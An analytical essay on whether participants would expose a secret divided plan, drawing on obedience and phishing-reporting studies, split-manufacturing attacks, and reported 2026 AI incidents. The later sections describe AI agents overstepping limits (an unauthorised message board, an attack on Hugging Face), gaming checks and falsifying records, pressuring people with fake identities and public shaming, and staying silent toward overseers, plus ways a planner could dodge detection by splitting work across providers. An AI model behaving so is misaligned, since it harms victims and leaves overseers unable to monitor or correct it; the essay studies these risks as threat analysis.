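In *To defy or not to defy* (2012), the psychologists Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange measured refusal and reporting in the same experiment. They tested 149 students at VU University in Amsterdam, one at a time. A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each student for the names of a few fellow students. He then said he wanted to repeat a study of isolation in which six people in Rome had panicked and some had hallucinated. He said two had asked to stop, but he had carried on because stopping would have spoiled his data.

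The experimenter wanted the student to write an enthusiastic message persuading fellow students to take part, without mentioning the dangers. He left the student alone for three minutes to think about it. He then took the student to a room with a computer, a mailbox and forms for reporting the study anonymously to a university research committee, and went away for another seven minutes.

Of the 149 students, 114 (76.5 per cent) wrote the message and reported nothing, 21 (14.1 per cent) refused but did not report the study, and 14 (9.4 per cent) reported it. The researchers described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do. Of these, 64.5 per cent predicted that they would report the study, and 3.6 per cent predicted that they would do as the experimenter asked.

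This gap matters for the claim that somebody would surely have spoken up about a secret plan, because people who make it may be imagining what they would do themselves. If ten people independently see the same wrongdoing, and each has the 64.5 per cent chance of reporting it that the students predicted, at least one report is practically certain. At the 9.4 per cent the experiment found, the chance of at least one report is 63 per cent with ten people and about 95 per cent with 30. Even the lower rate therefore seriously threatens a plan whose participants can all see that something is wrong.

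Nine of the 14 students who reported the study had first written the message, so a planner can't assume that somebody who did the job has kept quiet about it. Of the 26 students who refused to write the message, only five filled in a form to report the study. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange suggest that some of the others may not have realised they could do anything more. They seemed to lose interest in their surroundings, including the mailbox.

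In the experiment, the students who complied, refused and reported did not differ significantly on any of six personality traits, so the results would give a planner little help in hiring people who are unlikely to report anything. However, only 14 students reported, which is too few to rule out a difference.

Compliance depends heavily on the situation. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying Unjust Authority*, ordered participants to make 15 increasingly hostile comments to another person, who was secretly working with the researchers, and only 30 per cent went through with it. Compliance may have been lower than in Amsterdam because these participants had to insult someone taking part with them, while the Amsterdam students only had to write a message that might lead to harm later. An unwitting participant in a takeover plan would be even further removed from anyone the plan harmed,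 and wouldn't know that there was a victim.

In an informal survey of Mechanical Turk workers for HuffPost's *Amazon Mechanical Jerk*, 68 per cent of respondents said they had come across a task they thought unethical, and 39 per cent of those said they had reported at least one to Amazon. This is higher than the Amsterdam figure of 9.4 per cent, but the two may be consistent, because someone who reports 9.4 per cent of such tasks has a 39 per cent chance of having reported at least one after meeting five. The survey also relies on workers' own accounts, and the Amsterdam students' predictions are a reason to treat those with caution. Workers who looked into their clients' backgrounds were no more likely than others to report an unethical task.

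### A reporting button in a large company

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) is a field study at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. It also added a button to their email program for reporting suspicious messages, and all the reports went to the same desk.

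The employees reported 11,035 of the 117,864 fake emails, or 9.4 per cent. This is about six times the rate that Lohn and Jackson assumed in their phishing model. About 10 per cent of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, 20 per cent within 15 minutes, and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour.

Few people report an email quickly, but a large group usually includes someone who does. Each recipient has roughly a 0.94 per cent chance of reporting within five minutes (a tenth of 9.4 per cent). If the company emails many people at once and they react independently, the basic formula gives a 61 per cent chance of at least one report within five minutes from 100 recipients, and 99 per cent from 500. For 100 recipients, the chance rises to about 96 per cent within half an hour. The desk needs only one report to raise the alarm, so it can do so even though more than 90 of the 100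 recipients will never report the email.

Lain and colleagues describe a similar example with 100 recipients and expect a report within five minutes "with high probability", which is a little optimistic given the average figures. Their reporting speeds for a mass attack are also estimates, because the company sent the emails at random times and the researchers couldn't observe how people respond when everyone in an office gets the same message at once. Colleagues might warn each other, or each might assume that somebody else had already reported it.

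Reporting was also concentrated in a minority. If all the employees had been equally likely to report each of the eight emails, about 54 per cent would have reported at least one. In fact, only 29 per cent reported any email in 15 months, even counting real ones. This hardly lowers the chance that someone in a large group will report, because the group will contain plenty of people who report things, but it matters in a small one. If someone picked four employees at random, as in the example of the rented office, there would be about a one in four chance that none of them had used the button.

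Each of the eight fake emails drew between 832 and 2,538 reports from employees, so none fooled everyone. This is some evidence against the possibility of a cover story that nobody sees through, like the one in the earlier model. But two-thirds of the employees saw a warning above each fake email that it looked suspicious, which may have prompted some of the reports. A planner's job advertisement would carry no such warning unless the hiring website added one.

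The warnings made people more careful. Employees who saw no warning clicked on 3,964 of the fake emails, while a similar number of employees who saw a short warning clicked on 1,427. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion worked no better than the short one. Hiring websites might therefore benefit somewhat from putting a brief notice on jobs from clients they can't identify, even if it doesn't explain the danger.

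The company's training had the opposite effect. Half of the employees were sent to a page about phishing if they fell for one of the emails, and this group went on to take dangerous actions, such as typing in a password, more often than the other half (2,730 times against 2,155). In a questionnaire afterwards, 43 per cent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. They may have thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. The visitor who asked about the odd pipes at Walter Somers received similar reassurance when he heard that the authorities knew all about them.

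Some people also raised the alarm after being fooled. Among employees who did not see the training page, 6 per cent of those who took a dangerous action then immediately reported the email. An unwitting participant who realises what he has done may do the same, although the planner may already have what it needed from him.

Many of the reports the desk received were mistaken. Of 7,191 reports about emails that were not part of the experiment, 3,531 concerned harmless messages and 2,371 concerned spam. Software sorted most of them, so staff had to make only about one and a half decisions a day. In the last five months, the desk received 918 reports of real phishing emails, and a search for similar messages found 252 large campaigns totalling 28,830 emails.

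These are almost ideal conditions for pooling reports, because the emails in a campaign resemble each other and one report helps the desk find the rest. Reports about the different fragments of a divided plan would be much harder to match.

### Inferring a chip from part of it

A fragment that looks harmless can still contain information about the rest of the plan. A person's postcode, sex and date of birth each reveal little, but Lasecki and colleagues cite a finding that the three together identify 87 per cent of people in the United States. Engineers have studied a similar problem in *split manufacturing*, which divides the making of a computer chip between two factories so that neither can copy the design.

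An advanced factory makes the transistors (the chip's switches) and the lowest layers of wiring. A second factory, which the designer trusts, adds the upper layers, including the wires between the chip's main blocks. The first factory does the expensive work and sees nearly all of the components, but not how the blocks connect.

*Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2013) showed that someone in the first factory can often work out the missing wires. Design software puts components that need connecting close together, because short wires are faster, so an attacker there can guess the connections by joining each loose end to the nearest suitable one.

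Some simple rules narrow the choice further. For example, an output has to lead to an input, and a chip rarely contains loops that feed a signal back into itself. Each input to a block normally has a single source, which reduces the number of possible arrangements of N missing wires from 2 to the power N² to N! (N × (N − 1) × … × 1). For five wires, this is a reduction from about 34 million to 120.

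Rajendran and colleagues tested the method on nine standard circuits, each divided into two blocks. It recovered an average of 96 per cent of the missing connections, and all of them on the smallest circuit. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) explains that the clue comes from the design software, which has to work on the whole chip before anyone divides it and so leaves hints of the whole design in the part that the first factory receives.

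A planner that designs something as a whole and then divides it could make the same mistake. Each part has to fit the others, so its size, connectors and delivery date can reveal something about them. For instance, someone who received only a rack could estimate how many machines it was for.

Rajendran and colleagues also tested a defence that swaps some of the connection points so that the nearest one is wrong. The attacker still got 87 per cent of the connections right, but an average of 42 per cent of the reconstructed chips' outputs were wrong. The aim was 50 per cent, because an attacker could correct a chip that is always wrong by reversing its outputs. Most designs needed no more than 20 swaps.

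The defence makes the copy useless to a thief, who needs a working chip. It would be less useful for hiding a takeover plan, because an investigator can stop the plan without reproducing it. If she can infer 87 per cent of the connections between its parts, she may well know enough to start asking questions.

Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Split Manufacturing*, noted that a newer attack had shown most earlier schemes for hiding a chip's design to be highly vulnerable, and proposed different layouts. Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2018), in *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing*, gave the first factory a deliberately wrong design and corrected it in the upper layers. The first factory then learns less about the real chip, but the final stage has to contain the correction.

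For a divided plan, this would mean giving suppliers misleading fragments and leaving the assembler to correct them. The suppliers would learn less, which would weaken the exposure objection, but the assembler would need instructions for telling the real plan from the false one, which would strengthen the assembly objection.

The chip experiments are better evidence about what an investigator could learn from a seized part than about what an unwitting participant would notice. The attacker in the first factory knows that the designer is hiding something, has most of the design and can use software to search for the rest. The driver has eleven boxes and no reason to investigate.

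### Low stakes, short tasks and trusted clients

The stakes were low in all the experiments on people. A worker who turned down the credit card job lost five cents, and a student in Amsterdam could refuse and still get his seven euros or course credit. A driver who needs the work to pay his rent has a stronger reason to carry on and say nothing, so the experiments probably overstate how often people would refuse.

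Reporting was also unusually easy. The students had a form, a mailbox and seven minutes alone, and the company's employees only had to press a button. The researchers had told the students that the isolation study was dangerous, whereas a planner would try not to reveal any danger. Both reporting rates, 9.4 per cent in each case, are therefore poor estimates of how often the driver would report his client.

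Trust probably helped the planner. Students expect a university to look after them, and Mechanical Turk workers may assume that Amazon removes the worst jobs. Some of the students who complied said afterwards that they did so because the experimenter had asked them to or because it was the task. A client they had never met would have less authority than a man in formal clothes, so people might find it easier to refuse. But if the job was only to collect a parcel, they might not think about authority at all.

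The tasks were also short. The Amsterdam session lasted about 40 minutes, and copying out a credit card takes less than a minute. The phishing study ran for 15 months, but each email was a separate event, so employees had no single client to grow suspicious of. None of these experiments gave people ordinary errands for the same absent client month after month and counted how many began to wonder about him. Such an experiment would show whether the driver's exposure rate rises by his sixth delivery.

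## What AI agents have done with people and with each other

Websites where AI agents hire people could one day supply this evidence, since people there run ordinary errands for clients they never meet. So far, the errands on RentAHuman are too brief for that. Krook found listings for taking a photograph, tasting a food product and surveying the quality of a high school in Haiti. One listing, posted by an agent in February 2026, was for someone to meet "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi.

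There is little independent evidence of real use. Semafor reported that an agent had paid for a beer delivery, but the thousands of ads don't show how many jobs were finished. Krook calls the site opaque about its operation and funding, and suspects that some users only want something funny to post. The Pepsi job would have taken about half an hour, and the ad made it clear that an AI had written it. An agent can evidently advertise for a stranger's help, but such jobs don't show how long the stranger would keep helping before becoming suspicious.

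### Who is guilty when the client is an AI

Krook is mainly concerned with who would be guilty if such errands added up to a crime. The law generally protects an unwitting participant as an innocent agent. In *Saunders & Archer*, which Krook cites, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, but not the wife. The driver with the eleven boxes would have the same protection as long as he didn't know the essential facts of the crime, even if he believed a false story about the job.

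In such cases the court can usually convict the person who gave the orders, but it can't convict an AI. Krook considers five scenarios, each with a user, an AI agent, a developer and a hired person, which makes 20 possible defendants. Only one of them, a user who deliberately orders the crime, is clearly liable. Ten might be, depending on what they knew, intended or neglected, and nine would not be.

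If nobody can identify the user, the hired person may be the only human the police can find. Krook thinks this could give the police a strong incentive to hold him responsible. The hired person might also be their best witness, because the agent may have told him whose idea the job was.

Krook suggests two ways to make hired people more careful. One is a duty of care, which courts might develop over time. Anyone working for an AI agent would have to take reasonable steps to check that the job was lawful, for example before accepting a huge transfer of money. The other is strict liability, which requires no guilty intent, for risks that are common knowledge. Krook proposes strict liability in the paper's introduction and conclusion, but the section on hired people discusses only the duty of care and existing law, so it isn't clear how far strict liability would go.

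### Whether liability would make people ask questions

If only people who know about a crime are guilty, a driver with doubts is safest when he asks nothing. Treating wilful ignorance as knowledge would remove that protection, but he could get it back by asking his client. If the client sent a convincing lie, the driver would have an honest belief, a message to show the court and less reason to wonder. Similarly, when the chairman of Walter Somers asked about the odd pipes, he was told that they were for a petrochemical plant. The driver's questions are more likely to expose a plan if he asks someone other than the client, such as a bank or the police.

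A duty of care could also affect a driver who suspects nothing, if it required him to check who his client was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of participants check and report what they find, and that the duty raises this to 5 per cent. In a plan with 20 independent participants, the chance of at least one report rises from 33 to 64 per cent. However, a duty that applied only to work for AI agents would have little effect if the planner pretended to be human.

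Strict liability would make hiring harder for the planner, because some people would turn down unexplained jobs, but it might also discourage those who had already done one from reporting it. A driver who worked out after his sixth delivery what the boxes were for would already be guilty, however many questions he had asked, so reporting his client would mean reporting himself. Protecting anyone who came forward promptly would reduce this problem, much as leniency programmes do for cartels.

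### Two people who said no

Agents have also pressured people who were not working for them. Krook describes a coder who rejected an AI agent's code early in 2026. The agent then wrote and published an attack on him, which he took as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

In July 2026, an agent made a more elaborate attempt during test runs by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It used fake identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project, who decides which changes go into the software, to accept malicious code. The maintainer rejected the code.

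A maintainer is much better placed than the driver to notice something wrong, because he can read the code he receives, he knows where it will go, and checking strangers' work is part of his job. He also performs something like an assembly step, since the code does nothing until he adds it to the program. If he refuses, the attempt fails even if he tells nobody, whereas a planner can replace a driver who refuses.

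People often trust a proposal more when several others support it. The fake identities could have weakened this safeguard too, because one agent could supply all the supporters. Maintainers can protect themselves by reading the code rather than relying on the number of people in favour of it.

The coder's case became known because he wrote about it. Someone who had given in, or had never noticed anything odd about the code, would have had no such account to write.

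### A company that received every piece

In November 2025, Anthropic reported on an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002. According to Krook, Chinese hackers used a version of Anthropic's Claude to plan and carry out a cyberattack on thirty targets around the world. The hackers presented the work to Claude as a series of harmless tasks.

The hackers split their work into fragments but sent them all to the same company, so Anthropic could look at them together and recognise what they were for. Each fragment may have fooled Claude, but the hackers also had to hide the pattern from the people who ran the service. By contrast, if a planner gives five fragments to five contractors, each contractor remembers one job and has no reason to contact the others.

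Anthropic still had to find the campaign among many ordinary requests. Security firms have good reasons to ask an AI to look for weaknesses in a system, so one such request proves little. Anthropic had all the pieces but did not stop the campaign before it succeeded against a small number of the targets.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once, each supposed to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran under reduced safeguards.

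Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records and found that about 1,200 agents had discovered an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents later attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

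Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. They believed a program would read the record of their work to check how they had reached their answers, and they hoped to learn about this check from Hugging Face's systems. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't using any such check.

Some agents in the attack handed out tasks to others, but anyone on the message board could see what the work was for, so the attack was not a divided plan. Many agents recognised that the work went beyond what they were allowed to do, which makes them knowing accomplices in the terms used for people.

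The main text of the investigation doesn't separately describe the roughly 500 agents that didn't join the attack, but its figures suggest that most of them missed it rather than refused to take part. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined, so only about 50 stayed out. Most of the other 450 had probably stopped running or arrived later.

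A few agents held back. One decided the activity was malicious and avoided it. Another kept using access it had obtained illegitimately, but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines.

One agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. The objection was ethical, but it also left the agents with one fewer possible witness. Other agents had already requested access to private datasets and a few had received it, which made any owner who approved a request an unwitting participant.

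No agent tried to alert a human. A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, while others saw no way to report and didn't look for one. One agent that saw a security problem called for urgent action on the message board, in effect reporting the problem to the agents involved in it.

In the Amsterdam experiment, 9.4 per cent of the students reported the dangerous study. At that rate, about 66 of 700 independent participants would report it, and the chance that none would is practically zero. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the students had a form and a mailbox in front of them.

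### Why copies stay silent together

If the 700 agents had been independent, their silence would suggest that each had less than about a 0.4 per cent chance of alerting someone. But about 95 per cent of them were copies of a single research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies have the same training, so a request that seems acceptable to one will probably seem acceptable to the others. Their silence is therefore closer to one observation than to 700. Shared training is a stronger common cause than a shared cover story, because people who hear the same story still differ in what they know and how curious they are.

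OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some of that training happened while agents were already using an earlier unauthorised message board, so the copies may have picked up the habit during training. They also seemed to understand each other's cryptic messages immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the copies were so alike.

The presence of other agents gave them another reason to take part. One justified continuing with the attack by writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it." An analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the supposed check or access to it, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to find out something useful to the others, a loyalty that a hired driver is unlikely to feel towards a technician he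 has never met.

A planner could exploit this similarity by testing a cover story on one copy of a model in private and then using it on a thousand. A developer could also benefit by training the model to report suspicious work reliably. Nearly every copy would then tend to do so, and the planner would gain nothing by recruiting a different one. One agent refused to do what hundreds of others did, so the copies are not perfectly alike. With enough copies, some agent will object even if objections are rare, but that won't expose the plan unless the agent also tells someone.

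In their investigation, Wijk and colleagues relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records. They noticed that these copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. This makes the count of agents that considered alerting a human less certain than the finding that none alerted one, since anyone who had received an alert could have come forward.

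### How people found out

People learned about the agents from monitoring software, a breakdown and the victim. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents went on using message boards |
| 27 June | Monitoring software flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to a test | Staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop |
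| 4–5 July | Agents' traffic put a shared service out of action, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems | It shut the intruder out and announced the attack on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Monitoring software flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them with the attack |

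OpenAI made the connection eight weeks after the first sighting. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered, although other staff had noticed it in May and June. As in the supergun affair, one organisation had several clues but did not connect them.

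Hugging Face was much quicker, shutting the agents out two days after the attack began in earnest on 11 July. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company caught the intrusion itself and said that an autonomous AI system was responsible. It was also lucky, because many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had suddenly stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know.

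Hugging Face had been looking for an attacker, while OpenAI had been investigating its agents without knowing whom they had attacked. The two companies connected their cases after OpenAI found stolen login details among files its agents had left behind. It told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those details because of the attack. Pooling the reports worked because the same login details appeared in both companies' records. The records of the landlord, electrician and bank in the earlier example might have no such detail in common.

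The number of agents increased the risk of exposure because of their combined traffic, not because any of them talked. The traffic was heavy enough to break a service, which brought in investigators. A planner with a thousand machine helpers has to hide their use of computers and networks, even if all of them keep quiet.

Most of this chronology depends on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues concentrated on the last week. Their assignment did not cover the company's own investigation. However, OpenAI had little to gain by inventing warnings it had failed to act on.

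### Fewer witnesses and more records

None of these incidents involved a long physical project with an assembly step, so they can't show whether the technician in the rented office would work out what he was building. They are better evidence about the office work in a divided plan, such as writing advertisements, keeping accounts and answering the landlord, which agents could do instead of people, leaving fewer people who might mention the job to a friend. Krook says the espionage campaign would have taken a whole team of human hackers without agents.

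Suppose a plan needs 20 people for six months, and each person has a 1 per cent chance per month of exposing it, a rate invented for this example. The chance of exposure is 70 per cent. If agents replace 12 of the people, it falls to 38 per cent. But if all those agents run on one company's service, and the company has an even chance of recognising the plan from its records of the agents' work, the total chance of exposure is 69 per cent, almost the same as with 20 people.

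Records of AI agents can be very complete. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and estimated that the agents in their records had sent well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. The supergun investigators had no such record of what each worker was thinking when he made the tubes.

But someone has to read the records in time. The messages were on OpenAI's own systems throughout the attack, but OpenAI didn't connect them with Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. The outside investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing, even with AI doing most of the reading.

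Agents can also tamper with records. In the investigation, agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records. The examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the check they expected rather than people. More extensive falsification would have been harder to find.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents built by leading AI companies escaped from tests, made up their results or did things their users had not wanted. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. Future agents could be better at hiding what they do, and a developer that relied on its records might then get less warning.

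A planner could also avoid leaving all its records with one company. Krook considers agents from several AI companies working together, and users who run open models that don't require an account. Each company would then receive only part of the work, and a model running on the planner's own computers would leave no record with a provider. To find such a plan, companies would have to compare what they had seen, as suppliers of synthetic DNA would to find an order that a customer had split among them.
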